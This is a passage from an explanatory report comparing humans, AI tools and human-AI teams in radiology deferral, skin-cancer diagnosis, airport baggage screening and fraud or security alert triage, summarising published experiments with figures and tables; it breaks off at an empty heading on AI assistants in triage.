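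Admitting ignorance can raise a model's score substantially. The 200 cases carry 2,000 points, so a fully confident answer gains 10 points if right and loses 10 if wrong. A model that gave fully confident answers every time and got 120 cases right would score 1,200 − 800, or 400. If it had answered "I don't know" on 50 of its 80 errors, it would have scored 900 with the same 120 correct diagnoses. The penalty is still mild by medical standards, because a confident guess gains points on average whenever it is more likely right than wrong. A hospital that considered a confident error nine times as bad as passing on a case the model could have solved would want it to answer only when it was at least 90% likely to be right.

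RadLE 2.0 also has a "handover index", which measures how suitable a model is for deferral. It combines the model's reliability on the cases it answers itself, the number it answers, and how well it passes uncertain cases to a specialist. The number of cases answered is included because a model that passed on every case would make no errors but save no work. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 scored highest on the index. A different model led on each of accuracy, the confidence-weighted score and handover, so a hospital that chose the most accurate model would not get the best one for deferral. Many open-weight models (those anyone can download and run) and models trained for medicine would be poor choices for deferral, because they attempted nearly every case and were often wrong with medium or high confidence.

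The index covers only the model's part of the arrangement. The radiologists' score came from all 200 cases, but a team's accuracy would depend on how the radiologists did on the cases the model handed to them.

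## Who gains from AI advice on skin cancer, and who is misled?

Doctors check a mole or other skin lesion for cancer with the naked eye or through a dermatoscope, a lit magnifier that shows structures below the surface. They then decide whether to remove it, monitor it or leave it alone. AI programs classify lesions from ordinary photographs or from dermoscopic images, which are taken through the magnifier. The programs' likely users range from dermatologists to general practitioners with little training in skin disease, so dermatology is a good field for studying whose decisions AI improves.

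Few researchers ask who gains from AI advice on skin cancer and who is misled by it. *Human-centered AI as a framework guiding the development of image-based diagnostic tools*, a systematic review, looked at 93 papers from 2023 on AI for diagnosing skin cancer and found that only three had tested dermatologists both with and without the tool.

### Four kinds of advice

*Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues, 2020) reports the best-known experiment. Its 302 participants came from 41 countries and included 169 dermatologists, 77 dermatology residents (doctors training in the specialty) and 38 general practitioners. Each test had 28 dermoscopic images of pigmented lesions, four for each of seven diagnoses. Participants diagnosed each image alone, then saw one of four kinds of support and could change their answer.

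| Support | What participants saw | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AI probabilities | The AI's probability for each of the seven diagnoses | Rose from 63.6% to 77.0% |
| AI malignancy score | One probability that the lesion was malignant | No improvement |
| Similar images | Images with known diagnoses that the AI rated as similar | No improvement |
| Crowd opinion | How often 511 earlier human raters had chosen each diagnosis | Improved |

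The first three kinds of support came from the same image classifier, so whether it helped depended on how it presented its output. A malignancy score cannot show which of seven diagnoses is right, though it might help a doctor decide whether to do a biopsy. Participants spent about 17 seconds on the similar images and 5 on the probabilities, and they looked at fewer of these images as the test went on.

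The AI alone scored 77.7% when averaged over the seven diagnoses, which is the right comparison because every test contained equal numbers of each diagnosis. Participants who saw its probabilities scored 77.0%. This was a large improvement on their unaided accuracy (augmentation), but they did not beat the AI alone (no synergy), although the paper's abstract says that good AI support beats both AI and physicians alone. A statistical combination of the AI's probabilities with the pooled opinions of many people did beat the AI. On 600 images, this combination scored 81.0%, the AI 76.9% and the pooled opinions 73.7%.

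### Does the benefit shrink with training?

Less experienced participants tended to gain slightly more from the AI in this experiment. The correlation between experience and gain was −0.18, so experience accounted for about 3% of the variation in gain between participants. Confidence may matter more. Experts who were unsure of their first diagnosis gained 13.4 points from the AI, while confident experts showed no clear gain (−0.7 points, 95% confidence interval −6.8 to 5.4). The researchers suggest that confident experts should ignore the AI or not use it. They inferred confidence from how quickly people answered, so a hospital would need a better measure before adopting that rule.

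*Human-AI interaction in skin cancer diagnosis* (Krakowski, Kim and colleagues, 2024) pooled ten studies that compared clinicians with and without AI, including the one by Tschandl and colleagues. With AI, overall sensitivity rose from 74.8% to 81.1% and specificity from 81.5% to 86.1%. The table shows the results by training, with d′ values calculated from the pooled percentages.

| Clinicians | Sensitivity without → with AI | Specificity without → with AI | d′ without → with AI |
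|---|---|---|---|
| Dermatologists | 81.8% → 86.5% | 79.2% → 87.2% | 1.72 → 2.24 |
| Residents and interns | 77.8% → 85.4% | 80.1% → 87.6% | 1.61 → 2.21 |
| Others, such as general practitioners | 66.3% → 79.3% | 70.1% → 80.9% | 0.95 → 1.69 |

All three groups became better at separating cancers from harmless lesions when they used AI. The least trained gained most, and with AI they did about as well as dermatologists without it. Dermatologists also improved with AI, so a gap between the groups remained. The comparison is rough because only four studies included the least trained group and seven included dermatologists, and they did not all use the same images or AI.

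Krakowski and colleagues did not pool results for AI alone. They excluded papers that only compared clinicians with an algorithm, and repeated the claim that AI-supported clinicians had beaten both unaided clinicians and AI alone in the 2020 experiment. Their figures are therefore evidence of augmentation but can't show whether there was synergy.

In a clinic, most of the benefit might come from avoiding unnecessary procedures. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 suspicious lesions are cancers. At the overall rates, AI would help clinicians find about one more cancer and raise 45 fewer false alarms.

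### The same advice, different patients

*Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones* (Groh, Badri and colleagues, 2024) tested 389 dermatologists and 459 primary-care doctors. The images mostly showed inflammatory diseases, so the results bear on skin cancer only indirectly. Doctors saw a single photograph, typed up to three possible diagnoses without a list to choose from, and then received one suggestion from an AI. The researchers randomly assigned half of the doctors to a real model that was right 47% of the time. The others saw suggestions from an improved version, which was right 84% of the time because the researchers had corrected 65% of the model's errors.

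With the real model, the accuracy of dermatologists' leading diagnoses rose from 27% to 36%, and that of primary-care doctors' from 13% to 22%. Both groups gained nine percentage points, but the paper reports relative improvements of 33% and 69%, which make primary-care doctors look like the main winners. Primary-care doctors did gain more when any diagnosis on the doctor's final list counted, rising from 17% to 47%, while dermatologists rose from 37% to 60%. With the improved model, primary-care doctors' leading diagnoses were four percentage points more accurate than those of unaided dermatologists.

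The researchers did not compare the AI alone with the doctors, because the AI chose among only eight diseases and "other", while the doctors could name any disease. That seems right, because choosing from a short list that probably includes the answer is an advantage no doctor in the study had.

Dermatologists and generalists were both about four percentage points less accurate on dark skin than on light skin. The AI showed no such drop. On the eight main diseases, it was right in 58% of cases on dark skin and 56% on light skin. But its suggestions widened the gap among generalists by five points, while the researchers found no clear widening among dermatologists. They suggest that generalists may not know which suggestions they can rule out on dark skin. A team can therefore be less accurate for one group of patients even when its AI is equally accurate for both, and testing the AI alone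 would not reveal this.

The screen layout had as large an effect as the AI. Doctors had buttons for keeping their diagnoses, adding the AI's suggestion to the list, or making it their leading diagnosis. Moving the button for the leading diagnosis from the top to the bottom lowered the accuracy of leading diagnoses by 12 points among AI-assisted dermatologists and 7 points among generalists, so the layout influenced specialists at least as much as generalists.

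### Are beginners easier to mislead?

If inexperienced doctors gain more because they defer more, they should also lose more when the AI is wrong. There is good evidence that they defer more. In the experiment by Tschandl and colleagues, the least experienced participants changed 26.0% of their diagnoses after seeing the AI's output, while experts changed 14.7%. Beginners tended to accept advice that contradicted their diagnosis even when they had been confident in it.

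To measure the effect of bad advice, Tschandl and colleagues gave 155 people a second test. For two of its images, they altered the AI's probabilities so that a randomly chosen wrong diagnosis ranked first. The typical participant gained 9.5 points from the unaltered advice and lost 6.3 points from the altered advice, and every experience group was susceptible. But only 14 participants had more than ten years' experience. If each took the test once, they made 28 judgments with altered advice, too few to show whether experts resisted it better than beginners.

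Groh and colleagues found much less harm. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, the share of correct leading diagnoses fell by 1.2 percentage points for both dermatologists and generalists, which could be due to chance. The relative loss may still have been larger for generalists, because they made fewer correct diagnoses to begin with. If doctors were as accurate on these images as on the rest, dermatologists lost about 4% of their correct diagnoses (1.2 of 27 points) and generalists about 9% (1.2 of 13).

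Two features of the experiment may have made bad advice easy to reject. Doctors learned the right answer after every image, so they could find out how often the AI was wrong. Whenever the AI predicted "other", the website suggested one of 36 less common diseases at random, which must often have looked absurd. A wrong diagnosis that resembles the right one is probably more dangerous.

Beginners seem to gain somewhat more from good advice, at least by some measures. It is plausible that they are also worse at rejecting bad advice, which would fit the mammography experiment with deliberately wrong suggestions, but the skin studies barely test this. Those studies do show that bad advice can mislead experts too. Because experts make more correct diagnoses on their own, bad advice can reduce their accuracy more than it reduces beginners', even if experts resist it slightly better.

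### Advice that comes with reasons

Showing the AI's reasons might help doctors tell good advice from bad. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested this with CORA, a language model that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites what it finds. Forty-six dermatology doctors each answered 16 written multiple-choice questions. They then saw CORA's answer and sources and judged whether the sources supported it. They could also change their own answer.

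The doctors made 736 decisions. Before they saw CORA's answer, the two had done as follows:

| Doctor's first answer | CORA right | CORA wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 473 | 48 |
| Wrong | 171 | 44 |

The doctors were right 521 times (70.8%) alone and 608 times (82.6%) with CORA's help. CORA was right 644 times (87.5%), so the doctors would have done better by accepting all its answers. Together they could have beaten CORA alone, since at least one of the two was right in 692 decisions (94.0%). The doctors adopted 64% of CORA's correct answers when they had initially been wrong, and kept 65% of their own correct answers when CORA was wrong.

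Their choices depended heavily on whether they thought a cited source supported CORA's answer. When CORA was right and they had first been wrong, they switched to its answer 77% of the time if they saw support and 34% of the time if they didn't. When CORA was wrong and they had first been right, they kept their own answer in only 8 of 23 cases if they saw support, but in 23 of 25 if they didn't.

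The citations may not be what changed the doctors' minds. The doctors rated the sources themselves, and those already leaning towards CORA's answer may have rated its sources more highly. An experiment that randomly attached convincing or irrelevant sources to the same answers could distinguish between the two explanations.

The case for explanations is weaker with images. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), 76 dermatologists each classified 16 dermoscopic images as melanoma or harmless mole, first with only the AI's diagnosis and then with an explanation added. The explanation named the features that suggested melanoma and marked where they were. Average accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7%, with 34 dermatologists improving and 20 getting worse. Some of the gain may have come from seeing the same images a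 second time.

Years of experience did not predict who benefited from explanations. An earlier study by the same group had found that explanations helped dermatologists more if they used dermoscopy more often, the opposite of what we would expect if explanations mainly helped beginners. The classifier scored 86.5% on the larger set from which the researchers drew the images, so even with explanations the dermatologists probably did no better than the classifier would have done alone. But it scored only 76.9% on images from a clinic not included in its training data.

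### When the doctor can examine the patient

A doctor in a clinic can change the lighting, look at the rest of the skin and ask how long a lesion has been there. An experiment that shows doctors only images takes this information away, just as an X-ray experiment does when it leaves out the patient's history. This makes doctors look weaker and AI advice look more valuable than it may be to a doctor who has seen the patient.

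Of the 12 studies that Krakowski and colleagues reviewed, only four took place in clinical settings, and each leaves a gap:

- In a Korean trial, Han and colleagues randomly assigned 576 patients to examination with or without AI. The doctors using it were trainees, and they could not use a dermatoscope.
- In a second Korean study, with 285 patients, the doctors using AI were again residents and interns.
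- In a Swiss study, seven dermatologists examined 114 high-risk patients with 1,204 lesions. If nobody had biopsied a lesion, the researchers took a diagnosis as correct when the dermatologist and two AI tools agreed on it, which cannot reveal an error that all three made. The meta-analysis used only the biopsied lesions.
- In a Chilean study of video consultations, dermatologists did not record their diagnoses before seeing the AI's output, so it cannot show whether the AI changed their accuracy.

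These studies provide little evidence on whether AI helps an experienced dermatologist who has the patient in the room. They do suggest that bad advice causes harm outside the laboratory, because Krakowski and colleagues report that doctors in Han and colleagues' trial performed worse when the AI was wrong.

Tschandl and colleagues showed 11 doctors, 8 of them dermatologists, images of lesions that those doctors had earlier examined in person, along with the AI's probabilities. The doctors were not told that they had seen the lesions before. The share of correct diagnoses rose from 55.6% to 75.0%. For benign lesions, the doctors switched from removal to monitoring in 7 of 45 decisions, with no increase in such switches for malignant ones. This suggests that AI can help even after a physical examination. But the study did not test a second look without AI for comparison, and it included only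 lesions that had been removed, so it could not count cancers that doctors had left in place.

AI also loses accuracy outside the laboratory. The classifier's share of correct diagnoses fell from 76.2% to 53.9% on photographs that patients took of their own lesions. When it could use all of a patient's photographs, it still flagged 95.2% of patients with skin cancer, but it also flagged about 41% of those without. The sample contained no melanomas. According to *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point*, a 2026 review, a meta-analysis of 53 studies found AI comparable to expert dermatologists, but only 3 of the studies were prospective, meaning they followed new patients instead of reusing old images.

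Multimodal language models, which accept images as well as text, could get some of the missing information from the patient's notes. *Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Clinical Dermatology?* (2026) tested such models on their own on real consultations, where they did much worse than on public benchmarks. The referring doctors' notes made them more accurate on average, but the models often relied too much on notes that were incomplete or misleading. A dermatologist who has read the same notes could then count the referring doctor's mistake twice, a form of correlation neglect.

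## What happens in baggage screening, where real threats are rare?

Suppose an airport X-rays 100,000 cabin bags, 10 of which contain a threat, and a machine checks them with 90% sensitivity and a 5% false-alarm rate. It flags 9 of the 10 threats and about 5,000 harmless bags, so its positive predictive value is 9 in 5,009, or 0.18%. With the same sensitivity and false-alarm rate, the positive predictive value was 27% when 2% of cases were real targets.

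These alarms include about 555 false ones for every real one. Searching every flagged bag is still worthwhile if missing a threat is more than 555 times as bad as a needless search, as it surely is for a bomb on an aircraft. But someone who has opened hundreds of harmless bags may stop expecting to find anything.

### Why people miss rare targets

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even if they have no machine to rely on. This is called the low-prevalence effect. In an experiment published in 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to search cluttered pictures for tools. The volunteers missed about 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and about 30% when only 1% did. In 2013 Wolfe and colleagues reported the same effect in 125 newly trained American airport officers, who found a larger share of the threats when half of the bags contained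 one than when at most 5% did.

The officers appear to have missed more threats mainly because they wanted stronger evidence before stopping a bag, rather than because they had become worse at telling threats from harmless objects. After they had worked through a batch of bags with many threats and learned the right answers, they went back to bags with few threats. They then stopped bags more readily than before and found more of the threats.

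Measuring such a shift is difficult because d′ assumes that the evidence varies as much among harmless bags as among bags with threats. Buser (2023), in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, explains that in X-ray images it varies more among the threats, and recommends dₐ, a related measure that accounts for the difference. Suppose that a screener finds 85% of threats with a 20% false-alarm rate, then raises their threshold until the false-alarm rate is 3%. With the spread of evidence that Buser considers realistic, they now find 66% of threats and miss more than twice as many as before. The screener's ability hasn't changed, and dₐ stays at 1.87, but d′ rises from 1.88 to 2.29, so a researcher relying on d′ would think that the screener had improved.

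A missed bomb is much worse than a false alarm, so airports try to keep screeners' threshold for flagging a bag low, though raising it when threats are rare would make sense if the two errors were equally bad. They do this by making threats seem more common. Threat image projection inserts fictional threats into about 1–4% of the X-ray images of real bags. It also records whether the screener notices them, so the airport can measure each screener's sensitivity.

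Buser found that this measure takes about 100 fictional threats per screener to be reasonably reliable, or about 5,000 bags if 2% of images contain one. She also found that the scores can be a valid measure of how well screeners detect real threats. However, she cites a study in which a third of the inserted images looked unrealistic, so screeners may sometimes be noticing a flawed image rather than recognizing a threat.

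### How automated explosives detection works

Trained screeners are good at recognising an ordinary bomb because it has a battery, trigger, detonator and wires as well as the explosive. A bare explosive is harder to recognise because it often looks like a harmless lump of organic material. A passenger could carry one through the checkpoint and add the other parts later. Explosives detection systems for cabin baggage help by drawing a red frame around anything in the X-ray image that might be explosive.

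According to CASRA's *Science & Security Issue 25* (2021), a newsletter from a Swiss research centre for airport security, most countries send every bag with a red frame to a second officer, who opens it or tests it for traces of explosive. Some countries instead let the first screener look at the framed area and dismiss the alarm, because searching up to 20% of all bags would hold up the queue.

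Human-AI teams in baggage screening can combine verdicts in two ways. If every alarm leads to a search, either the machine or the screener can stop a bag, which is called an OR rule. If the screener can dismiss alarms, the machine only advises. The research described next tested the second arrangement.

### When screeners ignore alarms

In *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance*, Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger (2020) tested 122 airport screeners on simulated bags, each screener using one of three aids. The last column of the table gives CASRA's figures for how often screeners stopped a bag when the aid raised an alarm.

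| Aid | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | Positive predictive value | Alarms followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical of current machines | 86% | 20% | 30% | 28% |
| Higher alarm threshold | 60% | 5% | 50% | 48% |
| Active on a quarter of bags | 21% | 5% | 30% | 32% |

The share of alarms that screeners followed was about equal to the share that were correct, but they did not always follow the correct ones. They followed correct alarms more often than false ones, yet with the first screening aid they ignored about half of the correct alarms on bare explosives. Researchers call this the cry-wolf effect, in which many false alarms lead people to ignore real ones.

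Teams beat the aid alone on some kinds of target but not others. They found 79–88% of ordinary bombs, far more than the two weaker aids flagged. Teams using either of the first two aids found fewer bare explosives than the aid flagged by itself. The screeners also dismissed most of the first aid's false alarms, so fewer searches partly offset the loss in sensitivity.

The experiment probably understates how often screeners at a real checkpoint would ignore alarms. For the first of the aids to have a positive predictive value of 30%, about 9% of the bags must have contained explosives. At an airport the share is 1–2%, even counting fictional threats and undercover tests. At that rate, the aid's positive predictive value would fall to about 6%.

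A second experiment used bombs that were harder to see. *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty* (Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger, 2022) tested 98 professional screeners on simulated bombs built into laptops and other electrical devices. One group saw the devices in separate trays without an aid, a second saw them in separate trays with an aid, and a third saw them inside packed bags with the aid. The aid flagged 75% of the bombs and had a false-alarm rate of 9%. Screeners knew these rates and had practised with the aid.

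| | Devices in trays | Devices in bags |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alarms that screeners ignored | 42% | 54% |
| Unflagged bombs that screeners missed | 60% | 82% |
| Bombs the team found (calculated from the rows above) | about 53% | about 39% |
| Bombs the aid flagged | 75% | 75% |

When devices were in trays, screeners with the aid found more bombs than screeners without it, so there was augmentation. But they found many fewer bombs than the aid alone, at about the same false-alarm rate. When devices were in bags, the team found 39% of the bombs and stopped only about 3.5% of harmless bags. With a threshold strict enough to match that false-alarm rate, the aid alone would still have found at least 55% of the bombs. The comparison is a little unfair to the screeners, who also had to look for guns and knives and probably raised some false alarms because of them.

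Huegli and colleagues attribute the missed unflagged bombs to screeners relying too much on the aid, a form of automation bias. The experiment can't confirm this for devices in bags, because no group searched those bags without an aid. The screeners may have missed 82% of the unflagged bombs because those bombs were almost invisible. Screeners' stated trust in the aid had no significant correlation with how often they followed it, so it did not help to explain their behaviour.

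The researchers recommend sending every flagged bag to a second search. If screeners had otherwise behaved the same way, that rule would have raised the share of bombs found to about 85% in trays and 80% in bags, but about 18% of harmless trays and 13% of harmless bags would also have been searched. An aid with a lower threshold and no screener would have found about as many bombs with the same number of searches. The screeners therefore added little to the aid on these well-hidden bombs, though only they were looking for guns and knives.

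### A mark in the wrong place

An aid that looks only for explosives can also distract people from other threats. Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, analysed results from 99 professional screeners whose aid flagged 75% of bombs and raised 32 wrong alarms. For one group, all the wrong alarms were on harmless bags, and for another, they were all on bags with a gun or knife outside the area the aid had framed in red. A third group had half of each.

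Screeners found fewer knives in the two groups where some frames were placed away from the knives, and detection differed by about 8 percentage points across the groups. Guns are easier to see, and the results for them were less consistent. Huegli and colleagues suggest that some screeners check the framed area, decide it is harmless and stop searching. They did not track eye movements, so this is a guess.

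The size of the effect at an airport is also uncertain. Misplaced frames appeared on half of the knife images in one group and a quarter in the other, yet the group with fewer misplaced frames detected knives no better. At a checkpoint, a bag with a knife would get a misplaced frame only about as often as any other bag gets a false alarm, which should make the problem smaller. But knives are much rarer at a checkpoint than in the experiment, and the researchers expect this rarity to make the problem worse.

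The aid's alarm was wrong about explosives, but the bag did contain a knife. If officers searched every flagged bag by hand, they would probably find it. This kind of false alarm leads to a missed weapon only when officers can dismiss the alarm on screen.

The same three groups of screeners found 90–93% of the bombs, while the aid found 75%, and their false-alarm rate was no higher than the aid's. They must have found at least 60% of the bombs that the aid missed. These were ordinary bombs with visible parts, so the screeners had evidence that the aid was not using. The team clearly beat the AI alone, but the experiment can't show synergy, because nobody searched without an aid and unaided screeners might have done just as well.

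### How close do people come to the best combination?

*Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* (Boskemper, Bartlett and McCarley, 2021) compared people's results with several statistical models of how a person's and an aid's judgements might be combined. Participants looked for a knife in colour X-ray images, with and without an aid that was right 93% of the time and displayed its answer as text. Three experiments varied when the answer appeared, how certain participants could be about what the target looked like, and how common knives were.

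In all three, the participants performed most like the worst strategy the researchers modelled, in which a person effectively tosses a coin to decide whether to follow the aid or their own judgement. A team like that can never beat its stronger member, because its accuracy is the average of the two members' accuracies. A person who is right 80% of the time alone would be right 86.5% of the time with this strategy, but 93% of the time by always following the aid.

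Better use of the aid would not have raised accuracy much above 93%. If the person's errors were independent of the aid's, and half of the bags contained knives, perfect use of a yes-or-no verdict would give about 94%. If the aid also showed how strong its evidence was, the best possible accuracy would be about 95.5%. So the main harm from combining the two judgments badly was the loss of accuracy that the aid already had.

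People who are shown that extra information may not use it well. In *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, Zhou (2026) gave 18 students a simulated subway screening task with an aid that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. The aid gave either a plain verdict ("danger" or "safe") or a graded one with two less certain levels in between.

| Aid's accuracy | Aid alone: d′ | Team with plain verdicts, compared with the aid |
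|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.05 | about 70% higher |
| 80% | 1.68 | about 41% higher |
| 90% | 2.56 | about 11% higher |

The benefit of adding a person shrank as the aid improved, as the theory predicts. With graded verdicts, the team using the most accurate aid had a d′ of only 1.87, well below the aid's own. But there were only six students at each level, and Zhou excluded one participant for being less accurate than the aid. Excluding a case where the team did worse than the aid makes the teams look better, so the 11% gain in particular may not be real.

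### Letting an algorithm clear the bag

Algorithms already clear checked bags without a person looking at them. Baker (2023), in *Smiths Detection launches automatic object recognition software*, reports that airports have used "alarm-only viewing" for years, in which an officer sees an image only if the machine has flagged it. In the United States, machines certified for checked bags use computed tomography (CT) to produce a three-dimensional image of each bag, and an algorithm decides whether to raise an alarm.

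Cabin bags are harder to automate because screeners must also look for guns, knives and other weapons. The newer software, called automated prohibited items detection, searches for these too. Regulators have begun to allow for it:

- In Europe, the 2016 text of the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015) already let "auto clear software" analyse a cabin-bag image in place of a screener. An amendment by the European Commission (2023) added the newer software, combined with explosives detection, to the list of accepted screening methods.
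- In April 2026, the European Civil Aviation Conference certified a system from the manufacturer Smiths Detection for alarm-only screening of cabin bags, according to Bielby (2026), in *Smiths Detection’s automated prohibited items detector gains ECAC certification*.
- In the United States, the Transportation Security Administration demonstrated "Image on Alarm Only" at Nashville's airport, as the software's maker, SeeTrue (2026), announced in June. A month later SeeTrue said that its software was in use at several airports hosting World Cup visitors, but there it presents its results to an operator.
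- In Singapore, Changi Airport was testing similar software in 2023. At that stage it only highlighted threats for officers, but the airport's eventual goal was for them to check only flagged bags, according to The Star's *Changi Airport trialling AI to improve security screening for carry-on luggage* (2023).

None of these announcements names an airport where cabin bags routinely pass without anyone viewing the image. They also give no figures for how many threats the software misses. Most of the recent announcements come from the companies selling the software or from trade magazines.

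With alarm-only viewing, officers in the 100,000-bag example would look at about 5,000 images. About 1 in 560 of those images would show a threat, instead of 1 in 10,000, which might weaken the low-prevalence effect a little. But nobody would look at the bag containing the one threat the machine missed.

The larger risk may be in the bags that officers do see. If officers could clear a flagged bag after looking at its image, and ignored correct alarms as often as the screeners did with the hidden bombs, they would stop only 4 or 5 of the 10 threats. If they instead searched every flagged bag by hand and found whatever was inside, they would stop 9, but they would have to open about 5,000 bags. CASRA considers searching 5% of bags feasible without extra staff. Opening a bag or testing it for traces of explosive also gives officers evidence that the machine lacked, whereas looking at the X-ray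 again mostly means rejudging the same evidence.

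## Does human review of fraud and security alerts add accuracy?

Banks and online shops look for fraud much as companies look for intruders on their networks. A model scores a stream of events, such as payments, logins or emails, and those that score above a threshold become alerts. Analysts then examine as many of the alerts as they have time for.

### When more alerts mean less fraud stopped

Suppose a shop receives 100,000 payments a day, and 100 of them are fraudulent. Its analysts can carefully examine 500 alerts a day, and they recognise 80% of the frauds they examine. If nobody examines an alert, the payment goes through.

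| Threshold | What the analysts do | Alerts | Frauds among them | Frauds stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Examine every alert | 500 | 60 | 48 |
| Low | Examine 500 alerts at random | 2,000 | 80 | 16 |
| Low | Rush through every alert and recognise half of the frauds | 2,000 | 80 | 40 |
| Low | Examine the 500 highest scores | 2,000 | 80 | 48 |

The lower threshold flags 20 more frauds, but the analysts stop fewer frauds than they do with the high threshold. If they sort the alerts by score, they do only as well as with the high threshold. With the high threshold, the model alone could stop all 60 frauds it flags by blocking every flagged payment, but it would also block 440 honest customers. The analysts let 12 of those frauds through but spare most of the honest customers.

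Having too few analysts has the opposite effect if the system acts on every alert that nobody cancels. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) uses a model rather than measurements to calculate what would happen in such a system if analysts could review all alerts instead of 12% of them. The false-alarm rate would fall from 12.6% to 0.7%, but detection would also fall, from 97.1% to 88.5%, because the model assumes that analysts wrongly dismiss one real attack in ten.

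### What fraud analysts do with a score

*How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) tested three professional fraud analysts on real payments to an online retailer. The retailer's model automatically approves low-risk payments and declines high-risk ones, so analysts mostly see the uncertain cases. The analysts first worked from the payment data alone, then with the model's score added, and finally with an added explanation listing the six features that had influenced the score most.

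The researchers had chosen the payments so that half were fraudulent. In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022), Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same analysts and the real share of fraud among uncertain cases, 15%. They also let the analysts pass a payment to a senior colleague. They measured "regret", the share of possible revenue lost through wrong decisions, counting a missed fraud as a loss of three times the payment's value and a wrongly blocked sale as a loss of 0.8 times the sale's value.

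| What analysts saw | Accuracy, 2021 | Time, 2021 | Accuracy, 2022 | Regret, 2022 | Time, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 62% | 60 s | 77% | 9.5% | 79 s |
| Data and score | 51% | 45 s | 82% | 8.9% | 51 s |
| Data, score and explanation | 57–60% | 43–50 s | 81–83% | 9.7–11.6% | 58–67 s |

In both experiments, the score made analysts faster. In the first, it also seemed to make them less accurate, leaving them little better than a coin toss, but that drop was significant only at the lenient 10% level the researchers had chosen (p = 0.08). In the second, accuracy rose, mostly because analysts blocked fewer honest customers. They caught no more fraud, and regret did not change significantly.

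In the second experiment, explanations slowed the analysts without improving their decisions. Lists of randomly chosen features worked about as well as real explanations, although the analysts felt more confident when they saw the real ones. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the model picks up the same signals as the analysts, so its score adds little to what they already know. If so, this is the overlap of evidence that limits any team, but neither study measured it. The experiment had only three analysts, who went through the stages in a fixed order, so practice may also have affected the results.

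Neither study scored the model alone on the uncertain payments, so neither can show synergy. A crude substitute is to approve all of these payments. In the second experiment, that would have been right 85% of the time, more often than the analysts were under any condition. But if fraudulent and honest payments had the same average value, it would have led to a regret of about 13%, worse than the analysts' 9–12%, so the analysts were probably more useful than blanket approval. A fairer comparison would be with the model using a single threshold that minimises regret, but these experiments don't show whether the analysts would have beaten it.

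Related experiments do measure AI alone, but none tests fraud analysts at work. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), people used a model that was 90% accurate to help them judge whether statements were lies, and they were right only 76% of the time. People are known to be bad at detecting lies, so they may have had little to add. *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection* (2026) compared people with seven language models as investment advisers. The people endorsed about 13–14% of the fraudulent investments and the models endorsed none, but the study reports no result for people and models working together.

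### Deferral to analysts who do not exist

A fraud team could also let software decide which cases go to which analyst. To develop such software, researchers need many decisions from each analyst, and companies rarely publish them. *FiFAR* (Alves, Sampaio and colleagues, 2023) therefore provides a dataset with 50 simulated analysts. Its one million bank account applications are also synthetic, generated by a model trained on real ones.

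In the simplest version, the model declines the riskiest 5% of applications in each batch. It passes the next riskiest to randomly chosen analysts until they reach their capacity, then accepts the rest. The researchers varied that capacity between 20% and 50% of applications, and in some scenarios half the analysts were absent. They counted a missed fraud as about 19 times as bad as wrongly declining an honest applicant.

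The model alone had a loss of 918 on this scale. Deferring cases to a mixed team of analysts reduced the loss to between 746 and 768, but it fell only to about 815 when all the analysts relied heavily on the model's score. Raising capacity from 20% to 50% made almost no difference, presumably because the model had already rated the extra applications as safe. Matching cases to individual analysts usually did worse than assigning them at random, perhaps because the training data contained too few frauds to learn which analysts were good at which cases.

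These results come from simulated analysts, so they are not evidence that human review works. To simulate an analyst's decision, the program starts with the right answer and flips it with a probability that depends on the application and the model's score. This gives the simulated analysts information that the model lacks. Alves and colleagues say that a real system would need data from real experts. A later paper on the same problem, *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024), also uses simulated analysts.

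### Real alarms about harmless events

In *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 people who work in security operations centres, which monitor organisations' networks for attacks, and interviewed 21 staff at seven centres. The 99% is one interviewee's estimate, and most of the alarms it covers were not mistakes by the software.

Another interviewee called these alarms "benign triggers", meaning that the software correctly detects what it was designed to detect, but the cause is harmless. For example, an alarm about an outdated version of Java is accurate, but a company may need that version to run an old program. Counting such alarms as errors makes the detector look worse than it is and obscures the analyst's contribution, which is often knowledge of the organisation. One team spent time investigating a surge of unusual traffic before learning that colleagues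 had installed a new security tool without telling them.

Independent information like this can make a team better than its software. Of the 20 people surveyed, 18 agreed that detection needs a human in the loop, but they were giving opinions about their own jobs, and the study did not measure how often analysts were right. The study opens with a case in which human review failed. In 2013 hackers installed malware on the network of the American retailer Target to steal customers' card data. Newly installed software raised an alarm, and a team in Bangalore passed it on, but the security centre in Minneapolis ignored it. The software could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's staff had switched that function off.

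The volume of alerts makes such lapses easier to understand. For *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) collected 115 million network alerts from a supercomputing centre over four years, about 79,000 a day. Slides by Yang (2024) list only 227 reports of true attacks there over two decades.

In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) measured accuracy by showing 12 employees of a security centre real alarms from that centre. The employees judged 83% of cases correctly, though they could rarely give a correct reason. Whether 83% is good depends on how many of the alarms were harmless. The experiment did not compare the employees with an AI deciding alone.

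### Do AI assistants improve triage?

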